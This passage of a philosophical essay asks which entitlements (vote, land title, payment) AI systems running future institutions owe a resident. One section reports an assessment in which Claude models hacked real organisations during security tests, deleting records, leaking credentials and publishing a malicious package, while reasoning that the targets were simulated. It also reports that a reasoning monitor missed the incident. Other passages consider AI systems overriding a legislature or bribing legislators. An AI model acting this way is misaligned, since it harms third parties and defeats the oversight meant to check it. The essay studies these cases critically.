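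Raz's theory contains some protection against this, because he thinks a political authority's ability to coordinate people is a major source of its legitimacy, perhaps the main one. If courts, banks and residents all plan around the statute, a fund that departs from it could do more harm than good, even if its formula is wise. This gives the system a reason not to change the formula suddenly, but a weaker reason not to change it at all, since a system that controls the fund can announce a new scheme and coordinate everyone around that.

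Raz also makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, even if they decide badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alf, who might have better friendships if government psychologists chose his friends, though it would still be better for him to choose them himself. A people's way of sharing its wealth may be a similar matter. Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgments and priorities, and that without such institutions, much of life can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp.

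An example from Simmons supports her. One state annexes another's territory without the inhabitants' agreement and then governs them justly. Most people think the annexation is still wrong. The fund system does something similar when it replaces the residents' settlement with a fairer one. Some philosophers reply that we condemn annexation only because real annexations bring violence and injustice. If they are right, an orderly change to the payments might be harder to condemn.

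It is also unclear how anyone would know that the system is the better judge. Nathan Adams argues that an authority must be trustworthy enough before it may exercise power over others. Doctors have licenses, and people can see whether their patients recover. A distribution of income has no such visible result, because people who disagree about justice also disagree about what would count as success.

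Even if the system is the better judge, authority may not come from accuracy. Thomas Christiano adapts a case from Bernard Williams in which George, who opposes the Nazis, accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory because he expects to do the job badly and they would otherwise find someone more competent. George may best serve the reasons that apply to him by following the Nazis' instructions, but it seems perverse to say that this gives them authority over him.

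Stephen Darwall objects from the other direction. A client who ignores a good financial adviser may lose money, but she isn't answerable to the adviser for it. Raz replies that a duty to follow someone needn't make you answerable to her. But Ana wants the system to be answerable to somebody. If it should follow the legislature only because that makes its decisions more accurate, then it makes a mistake when it wrongly stops her payment, but it doesn't necessarily defy anyone.

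### Authority among equals

Other philosophers base authority on equality instead of expertise. Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) starts from the fact that people need common policies but disagree about what those policies should be. It argues that a majority vote respects people by giving each person's view the same weight, even if an expert would be more likely to reach the right answer.

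Christiano develops a fuller argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He points to what he calls the facts of judgment: people disagree about justice, make mistakes about it, and lean, often without noticing, toward conclusions that suit their own interests and experience. If an official imposed a distribution in these conditions, people who disagreed with it would have only his word that he had counted their interests equally. Christiano thinks a just society must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. An equal vote does this even for those who lose. Someone who overrides the result puts his own judgment above everyone else's and so treats the others as inferiors.

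On this argument, the fund system's superior judgment doesn't entitle it to change the formula. Even if it is right about fairness, Ana has no way to see that it is. She could read its full reasoning and still honestly disagree, as philosophers do after studying one another's books for years. If AI systems one day find an argument about distribution that convinces nearly everyone who reads it, the residents could vote for the new formula themselves.

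Critics ask why it should matter so much that people can *see* they are treated as equals. If a secret adjustment made the payments fairer, the poorest residents would be better off whether or not they could see it. Christiano answers that people have a basic interest in being able to tell that their society respects them. That seems right, but this interest has to be weighed against what the poorest residents would gain, and someone who needed the extra $20,000 might weigh the two differently than Ana does.

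Daniel Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014) focuses on power instead of publicity. Suppose two friends are planning a holiday and one is paying. If she uses the money to get her way on every point, they are no longer dealing with each other as equals. Friends set such advantages aside when they decide things together. Viehoff thinks citizens should do the same, and that democratic decisions let them settle common rules without anyone's greater power shaping the result. The fund system's control of $200 billion is this kind of advantage.

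All three write about citizens. The fund system has no vote and perhaps no interests, so it could argue that it has no fellow citizens to treat as inferiors. One response is that the system is an instrument. On the democratic view, legislatures have authority in their own right, while the executive exists to carry out what they decide. This explains why the residents may insist on a fund that follows the statute, but not why the system itself should care.

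A better response considers how the system affects the residents' relations with one another. Suppose six million of them voted for flat payments and four million for payments by need. If the system switches to payments by need, the four million get their way because a powerful agent happens to agree with them. The residents then no longer share power equally, whether or not that agent is a citizen. A foreign government that rigged the count would wrong the majority in the same way. So an AI system needn't be one of the residents to have a duty not to upset their equality.

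If the system's interests matter as much as Ana's, it can object that a vote that excluded it didn't treat it as an equal. That complaint is serious and could weaken the system's duty to obey laws that burden it. But it would normally show, at most, that the system should have a vote too. As one voter among ten million, the system still wouldn't have the right to rewrite the formula alone.

Equality also limits what a legislature may do. Christiano holds that a legislature's authority ends when it openly violates equality, for instance by taking away some people's vote or basic liberties, or by leaving them below an economic minimum. Flat payments are not such a violation. But if the legislature of 2070 ordered the systems to strike a million residents from the voters' roll, the systems could refuse on grounds of equality, which is also why they must normally comply.

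Someone still has to judge when a law crosses this line, but that is easier than deciding which distribution is fairest. Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the error may be tiny, but anyone can see it without redoing the sum. An agent that departs from an authority's decisions only when they are clearly mistaken doesn't have to reconsider every decision. Disenfranchising a million people is a clear mistake, while paying everyone the same is at most a debatable one.

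Fallible people have an extra reason to correct only clear mistakes, because reconsidering every rule takes time and usually makes their decisions worse. A system that could review ten million cases well in a second would have less need to limit itself this way. Its reason to hold back would have to come from the residents' equality. That equality protects Ana only from the system. If a majority of her neighbors voted to end her payment while she was living comfortably, the legislature would still have authority.

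### Rules and judgment in the design of AI systems

Engineers can put some of this into practice by choosing which questions a system settles for itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should rigorously obey core parts of the law. Such an agent would be loyal to the person who instructs it but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman," which obeys the law only when that serves its principal.

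O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to values that developers choose. In 2024 Google tried to make its Gemini image generator produce more varied pictures of people, and it drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Many people took this as a sign that the company was building its employees' politics into its products. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law has a better claim to represent everyone, at least in a republic. People largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means, whereas no institution can settle disputes about ethics. A fund system built this way would pay Ana because the statute requires it, regardless of the system's or its operator's views on flat payments.

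Following the law still requires judgment. Suppose the statute promises payments to every "resident", and Ana spends seven months of the year abroad. The system could rely on its own reading of the word, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions and destabilize the legal order by acting on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore its own power to bribe the judge or hide evidence. Many questions about government conduct also never reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

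This method has a further weakness in 2070, because AI systems also run the courts. If the same model runs both the fund and the court, it is predicting its own ruling. Even with human judges, a single ruling could change the behavior of every law-following system at once, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to panels of judges drawn at random. They also don't think AI agents must obey every law. They consider murder and constitutional violations much more serious than jaywalking, and a statute about annual payments could be placed in either group. Ana would want her legislature to say in advance that it is among the laws AI agents must obey.

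Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties but not necessarily any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. It raises no problem of fairness for a system that isn't a person, but if a system were a person in Kant's sense, it would conflict with the equality he requires between persons.

AI companies already publish documents that describe how their models should weigh such things. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, generally favors good judgment over fixed rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it also lists a few things that Claude should never do, such as helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Claude should hold to these limits even against a persuasive argument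 for crossing one, including one it came up with itself. The same attitude is right for Ana's payment, where the fund system's argument for a fairer formula is dangerous because it is persuasive.

Anthropic also asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold it to account, and whether it operates in the open. An elected legislature that sets Ana's payment passes these tests fairly easily, while a fund system that rewrites the formula on its own authority fails at least the first two. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the *California Law Review*'s website, quotes Anthropic's instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

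OpenAI puts more weight on who gives the instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which every instruction has a level of authority, depending on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user. When instructions conflict, the model follows the one with higher authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models not to take on goals of their own, including enforcing law or morality. That would rule out what the fund system did to Ana. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should now be able to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

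In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in substance to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Ana's payment would make a good hard case. The legislators of 2035 intended her to have it, but the company operating the fund in 2070 may not want her to. Being faithful to human intent requires a way to decide whose intent counts, and a ranking of OpenAI, developers and users has no obvious place for a resident who is none of these.

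Both companies rely heavily on refusal as a safe way to disagree. As *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* explains, Anthropic wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector", which declines a task openly rather than secretly doing it badly. This works well when someone asks for help with something harmful, because nothing happens if the model declines. But if the system running the fund refuses on principle to administer a scheme it thinks unfair, Ana's money doesn't arrive. A conscientious human official would resign and let someone else take over. A system could do much the same by telling the legislature its objection and continuing to pay until there is a replacement.

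### Mistaking whose property is at stake

A system that accepts a duty to respect people's property can still fail to notice that something belongs to someone. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

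Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it, and went on to download user data and delete records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation.

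In July Anthropic had largely accepted such statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and these copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent of its actions. When researchers replayed the incident and asked the model why it was going ahead if there was a 5 percent chance that the target was real, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent.

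These models weren't trying to rob anyone, and most of them would probably have agreed that hacking strangers is wrong. When the researchers told Mythos 5 plainly that its target was on the public internet, it always gave up its original plan to upload the package there. Stronger hints that stopped short of this made it more likely to admit that the target might be real, but barely changed what it did. In a simulated version of the test, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything, and found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done.

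The same mistake could happen in many ways at a land registry. Engineers in 2070 might test the registry system on invented records and then accidentally connect it to the live ones. The system could delete Ana's title because it believed she was fictional, or transfer the plot of another resident with the same name. It could make either mistake without rejecting any principle of justice. If it had already deleted a thousand titles, it might more readily believe that the next one was fictional too.

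The system therefore needs a rule for when it is unsure, and the harm a mistake would do matters more than its likelihood. Suppose it estimates a 1 percent chance that a record is a real title to a plot worth $400,000. Deleting the record would carry an expected loss of $4,000, while messaging a human registrar costs almost nothing. But the calculation fails if the system can reason its estimate down from 1 percent to zero, as Mythos 5 nearly did. A fixed rule is safer. The system could be allowed to read any record but required to get outside confirmation before deleting one, however sure it is.

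Outside checks have to be independent of the system's own account. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A reviewer who read only the fund system's letter to Ana might be misled in the same way. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder of which systems the task covered stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. Ana is safer if the registry requires confirmation at the moment of deletion than if it relies on a principle the system learned in training.

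## Which entitlements survive when institutions are replaced

A rule against deleting records protects Ana only while people still use the registry that holds them. Suppose AI systems delete nothing but set up a new registry, payment fund and courts beside the old ones, and over a few years banks, judges and residents come to rely on the new ones. The old registry still lists the plot as Ana's, but nobody consults it. The natural duty of justice attaches to whichever just institution is in force, and this is its main weakness as a ground for her claims.

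### How an equally just order inherits the duty

Waldron's three tests for an institution all concern its present state, and he holds that nobody has a natural duty to support lost causes, among which he includes collapsing old regimes and governments in exile. If the new order is just and in control, it is also the salient one, so residents and AI systems owe it the support they used to owe the old order.

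The new order needn't treat Ana as the old one did. Waldron points out that one combination of welfare scheme and tax system can be as just as another. Rawls thought that either a private-property economy or a socialist one could satisfy his principles, depending on a country's history and traditions. Suppose the new order owns all land and charges Ana $12,000 a year in rent for her plot, but pays every resident $32,000 instead of $20,000. She farms the same field and still has $20,000 a year from the payment after rent. But she can't sell the plot, borrow against it or leave it to her daughter, and if it was worth $400,000, she has lost that much. If justice depends only on what residents have to live on, the new order could still be as just as the old.

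It may be impossible to say when the duty shifts from the old institution to its replacement. Suppose a new registry handles 5 percent of land sales in its first year and its share doubles every year, reaching 80 percent in the fifth. In the first year the old registry is the salient one, so the duty not to undermine just institutions forbids setting up a rival to draw people away from it. By the fifth year the new registry is salient, and the same duty forbids trying to bring back the old one.

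Some critics think this shows that natural duties never supply real authority. William Edmundson, as Wendt reports, says that a doctor who directs passers-by at an accident has only "leadership", which survives fewer mistakes than authority does. Matthias Brinkmann similarly distinguishes institutions that can impose duties directly from those that can only change what people's existing duties require by changing the facts, for example by giving people a signal to coordinate on. Wendt accepts that authority depends on performance on his account, but denies that this stops it from being real authority. He may be right, but if Ana's title depends on a signal that others follow, it will still last only as long as the signal does.

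### The annexation case

Simmons turns this feature of natural duty theories into an argument against them. His targets in *Democratic Authority and the Boundary Problem* (2013) include Anna Stilz's defense of the duty to obey one's own state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stilz holds that justice is a way of treating particular people, not a result to promote wherever one can do the most good, and that a citizen of a liberal democracy can treat her fellow citizens justly only by guiding her conduct by its law. This explains why a New Zealander can't just decide to support France's courts instead of her own.

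Simmons replies with a case in which one liberal democracy takes over another by force and gives its people full citizenship. They are now fellow citizens of their conquerors, so on Stilz's account they immediately owe obedience to the state that conquered them. Simmons thinks this is absurd and that a theory that implies it must be wrong. Ye, in *The Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, quotes a later version from Simmons's book *Boundaries of Authority* (2016), in which the United States moves its southern border barriers several miles south, governs the new strip fairly and gives full citizenship to the Mexicans who live there.

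Ana's case has the same structure, except that the distinction she cares about is between an old order and a new one instead of between two countries. If an AI-run order absorbed her country overnight, enforced just laws and gave her a vote, she would owe it her support the next morning, and so would the systems that ran the old registry.

Simmons thinks the underlying mistake is to base authority only on a state's present features, such as the justice of its institutions, and to ignore its past dealings with the people it governs. A review of his *Boundaries of Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that just institutions aren't enough to give a state the right to rule, but denies that this makes state boundaries impossible to justify. Huber, in *No right to unilaterally claim your territory*, finds a similar gap in Kantian theories. They may show that some authority must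 exist, but he argues that neither nearness nor existing occupation of the land establishes the authority of a particular state.

Some defenders accept the conclusion that Simmons finds absurd. Koch Mikalsen's *The Irrelevance of History* (2020) defends a theory on which a state's right to rule a territory depends on how well it now secures people's freedom. Someone who holds this theory can still condemn the annexation for destroying a just, working state. But she can't say that the conquered people may go on treating the old state as theirs.

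Wendt has a less drastic reply. On his practice account, rules have moral force only if the practice they belong to is justifiable, and he allows that a wrongful annexation can count against its being justifiable. He also thinks we can judge parts of a practice separately, so a state might have authority over its original territory but not over land it has just seized. By this reasoning, the new order could have authority over a region that joined it willingly and none over Ana's. But Wendt leaves the standard of justifiability open, so his account doesn't settle how long a bad beginning counts against an order that has since governed well.

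Li (2024), in *Justifying the State, Individual Uptake, and Territorial Annexation*, argues that good government can justify an annexation only if the annexed people accept it. If good government alone were enough, a state could "whitewash" its own wrong and would have an incentive to seize land first and justify itself later. It would also have shut out rivals who might have governed just as well. Li therefore thinks the annexed people should have the final say on whether the wrong has been put right. Defenders of the state sometimes answer that people need a state so badly that nobody can reasonably refuse one. Li replies that rejecting one particular state is not the same as rejecting every state.

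This would protect the residents, since the new order would have to win them over as well as govern them fairly. It would protect Ana less. If her neighbors preferred $32,000 and a lease to $20,000 and a title, the new order could cite their preference in response to her claim. Li's proposal also makes people's actual responses matter in a way that natural duty theories were meant to avoid.

### Titles that lapse

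An appeal to history could also hurt Ana. In *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights*, Miller notes that Simmons himself thinks few, if any, existing states have a clean enough past to be fully legitimate, and that nobody can now untangle who was entitled to which land. If a seizure in 2070 undermines the new order's claims, seizures before 2035 may undermine the titles the settlement confirmed.

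Waldron knows this problem from his own family. His great-grandfather was a laborer for one of the large sheep farms on New Zealand's South Island. The Waitangi Tribunal, set up in 1975 to examine Maori grievances, found that the British had acted unconscionably in acquiring 34 million acres there from the Ngai Tahu tribe for just over £14,750, about a tenth of a penny an acre at the time. The tribe kept 35,000 acres, roughly one for every thousand it gave up.

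Waldron nevertheless doubts that the land should simply go back. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, restates an argument he had made in 1992. Under the supersession thesis, an unjust act can create a situation that later stops being unjust because circumstances have changed. He illustrates it with groups living on a dry plain, each of which has its own waterhole:

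- While there is enough water for everyone, group G may keep group F away from G's waterhole. If every other waterhole in the area then dries up, G has to share, although it acquired its waterhole fairly.
- Suppose instead that F forces its way in while water is still plentiful. That is unjust. But if the other waterholes then dry up, F's use of G's water becomes what justice requires.
- Suppose, finally, that F could have moved to a distant waterhole if it had stayed at home, but its invasion has left it too far away to get there. G still has to share, because F's infant children would die on the journey and did nothing wrong.

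The last case means that a wrongdoer can help create the circumstances that make its gains legitimate. An AI-run order could take over Ana's valley and settle it with two thousand families who have nowhere else to go. Twenty years later, their children's need for water and housing would count against returning the land, however the families came to be there.

Waldron stresses that the passage of time alone doesn't have this effect. New Zealand's population has grown about twentyfold since 1840, and farming, roads and cities have transformed the value of the land. He thinks it would be incredible if justice required the same distribution now as it did then. Changes can also make an old injustice worse. In 2070, machines might produce so much food that nobody needed Ana's field, which would weaken the case for taking it. The machines might also require her land for power lines, but that would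 strengthen the case only if the power met a claim of justice.

Simmons rejects the thesis. Miller reports that, for Simmons, someone who works on a thing marks it as hers and owns it until she deliberately gives it up, even if other people have built their lives around it. Miller asks why this should be more than a convention, like the one that lets a holidaymaker reserve a sun lounger all day with a towel. Simmons's theory is also less protective than it sounds, because it limits everyone to a fair share of the earth, and the size of that share can change. For example, if the population of an island doubles, each person's equal share of its land halves.

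Miller finds it unfair to impose such losses when the newcomers' own state could have limited its population. This matters more for AI systems than for people, since a system might be able to copy itself a million times in an afternoon. If each copy had a claim to land, Ana's share would depend on the system's decision to copy itself. Miller's objection gives her a good answer only to copies made to claim land, not to systems that others created and that now have claims of their own.

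Other critics doubt that Waldron has described the wrong correctly. In an abstract quoted in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011), Sanderson argues that Waldron treats wrongs against Indigenous peoples as historic when they are also still going on. In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (2021), Harrison distinguishes returning a thing from making amends for taking it, and argues that a claim to amends can outlast a claim to the thing. Waldron partly agrees. He treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question and thinks that apologies and at least symbolic payments may be due. So Ana could lose the land for good and still have a claim against whoever took it.

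The same argument might apply to the settlement itself. Meyer and Waligore note in *Superseding Historical Injustice* that Waldron's later writings discuss the supersession of sovereignty and treaties as well as of land claims.

One objection is that the thesis rewards injustice that lasts long enough. Waldron replies that it does not permit anyone to act unjustly now, and that people should prevent or reverse an unjust seizure at once, even though it may someday become just. He thinks this prospect makes prevention more urgent, because the victims can foresee losing their claim. But he refuses to deny the thesis merely to deter wrongdoers, and compares doing so to hanging an innocent man to discourage other crimes.

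That is a good reply when someone can stop the seizure. If the AI systems are too strong to stop, the reply implies that the seizure is wrong for twenty years and that people must then accept it.

### A promise inside a just practice

The argument so far has set aside the promise of 2035 because the later systems didn't make it. But the state and some of the firms that made the promise may still exist in 2070. A hybrid answer combines their promise with the systems' natural duties.

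In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes promising as a practice defined by public rules, much as rules define a game. The main rule is that a person who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless an accepted excuse applies. That rule belongs to the practice and isn't by itself a moral principle. The moral obligation comes from fairness. If the practice is just and someone has freely used it for her own purposes, she owes it to the others in the practice to keep her word.

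On this view only the promisor acquires the obligation, but the practice that makes it possible belongs to everyone who relies on promises. Natural duties can therefore apply to people who never made the promise:

1. In 2035 the state and the firms made a promise to the residents under just rules, which gave Ana rights against them.
2. The rules still exist in 2070, and so do the parties that made the promise.
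3. Every agent has a natural duty not to undermine just practices, whether or not it has ever used them.
4. Stopping the state and the firms from keeping their promise undermines the practice that gives Ana her rights.
5. So the AI systems have a duty not to stop them, although the systems promised nothing.

Suppose a man who owes his sister $100 mails it to her. A stranger who takes the envelope has no debt to her, but he wrongs her by keeping her from getting what her brother owes. The system that runs the payment fund is in a similar position, as is Waldron's outsider, who persuades someone to break a contract.

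The hybrid view answers the objection from the fund system that pays by need, because the state's promise included the $20,000 sum. It also explains why Ana in particular has a complaint, since the state owes the money to her.

The fourth step is the weak one because the threshold objection applies to it. The practice of promising would easily survive if one resident went unpaid. The hybrid works better if it borrows the practice account's duty to respect what others acquire under a just practice. Then the stranger who takes the envelope wrongs the sister even if nobody trusts the mail less afterwards. Someone who rejects Wendt's duty can still use the fourth step against large defaults, such as a decision to stop paying everybody.

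The second step also needs a defense. States usually treat their debts as binding after an election, so a government that took office in 2068 still owes what its predecessors borrowed in 2035. But a legislature might say it can't bind its successors on matters of policy, and many laws about annual payments look more like policy than debt. If the legislature was always free to end the payments, the state never promised what Ana thinks it did, and an AI system that openly argued for ending them wouldn't be inciting a breach. If the settlement was a binding promise, a system that bribed or deceived legislators into ending the payments would wrong both Ana and the legislators.

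The hybrid also requires the practice to continue, because rights that exist under its rules have no force once those rules are gone. A new order could take over the old one's promises, as a bank takes over another bank's deposits when they merge, and then nothing need change for Ana. If it does not, the hybrid implies that whoever wrecked the old order acted wrongly, but it gives the systems that serve the new order no reason to pay her.

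The settlement also has to be fair. Rawls holds that an extorted promise is void from the start. Suppose the legislature had forced the firms to sign in 2035 by threatening to jail their directors, or the residents had kept every benefit and given nothing to AI systems that already had claims of justice. The promise would then give Ana much weaker rights, or none. Flat payments that ignore need are a much smaller fault, and Rawls's tolerance for mildly unjust laws suggests they wouldn't cancel a promise.

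The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other theories that combine principles, such as consent with natural duty or natural duty with fairness, and reports a doubt about whether several unsatisfactory principles can add up to a satisfactory theory. This doubt applies less to the hybrid, because the promise and the natural duty do different jobs. The promise determines what Ana should get, and the duty explains why the systems may not interfere. But the argument needs both parts, so it can fail in more ways. Someone who is 80 percent confident that the state's promise still holds and, independently, 80 percent confident that the systems have the duty should be only 64 percent confident in the conclusion.

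Wendt mentions a related theory that might support old entitlements a little longer than the hybrid does. Laura Valentini, in *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms*, argues that people should respect one another's genuine commitments to social norms if the norms are morally permissible and respecting them isn't too burdensome. This duty depends on what people are committed to, not on which institution dominates. If residents still treated Ana's plot as hers after the new registry took over, a system would have some reason to do the same. This reason would weaken as older residents died and younger ones got used to leases.

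### How the grounds compare

The table shows what each ground would require of the AI systems in 2070. Replacement means that an equally just order takes control and does not accept the old order's obligations. The promise in the table is one the system itself made to Ana, since the inherited promise doesn't bind it directly.

| Ground | Vote | Title | Payment | The institution is replaced | The settlement proves unjust |
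|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own promise | Protected | Protected | Protected, at the promised sum | Still binds if the promise covers this | Binds unless extorted or seriously wrong |
| Natural duty of justice (Rawls and Waldron) | Protected | Protected | Protected if justice or a just procedure requires it | Passes to the new order | Survives minor injustice |
| Practice account | Protected | Protected | Protected until the law changes | Ends with the old practice | Survives minor injustice |
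| Kantian respect | A hearing, not a ballot | Her body, not her land | Not protected | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hybrid | Protected | Protected | Protected, at the promised sum | Ends | Ends if the promise was unfair |

Promises protect entitlements best after an institution is replaced. Waldron allows that personal ties of promise or fealty might bind someone to a lost cause, although the cause's justice alone can't. If a system had promised to pay Ana $20,000 a year whatever became of the fund, it would still have to find the money elsewhere, if it could, after the fund collapsed, much as a borrower still owes a friend after the bank that handled the repayments has failed. No natural duty examined so far has this effect. A promise is less useful for protecting Ana's vote, because a system can promise to count her ballot and obey the result, but it can't ensure on its own that the legislature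 will still matter.

The duty that Rawls and Waldron describe protects the vote better than the other entitlements, even after institutions are replaced. If a just institution has to be democratic, any just successor must give Ana a vote, though it may count for less. If the new electorate had ten million residents and ninety million AI systems, the residents' share of the vote would fall from 100 percent to 10. Her land title is well protected while the old registry stands, but a just successor could turn it into a lease. Her payment is the least secure, because a successor could meet the same claims of justice with housing or medical care. A promise would have fixed which plot she holds and how much she is paid.

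On the practice account, Ana's title binds every system, but a takeover ends the rules that gave her the land. Even without a takeover, the legislature can change her payment. If the takeover was wrongful, the new order may have no authority over her, so she may owe it nothing. But its wrongfulness doesn't restore the old registry or oblige anyone to rebuild it. A system that had promised to restore her title after a collapse would have to try to do so.

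Respect protects the fewest entitlements, but they last the longest. No change of government would permit a system to drag Ana off her field, lie to her or refuse to hear her complaint, because her claim to decent treatment never came from the old order. She would have the same claim if the settlement turned out to be unjust, even if she had gained from the injustice. Kant's common law adds a conclusive right to the land, but the new order's law could define that right differently. A promise would have added the ballot, the plot and the money, which respect does not protect.

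The hybrid comes closest to a promise while the old order lasts, because it protects the exact payment and forbids the systems to stop the state from keeping its word. It also gives the systems a reason to oppose a wrongful takeover before it succeeds. But its content comes from the settlement, so it has the settlement's faults too. If the legislature extorted the promise of 2035, the hybrid gives Ana no claim to the $20,000, whereas a new promise freely made by the system in 2070 would have given her one.
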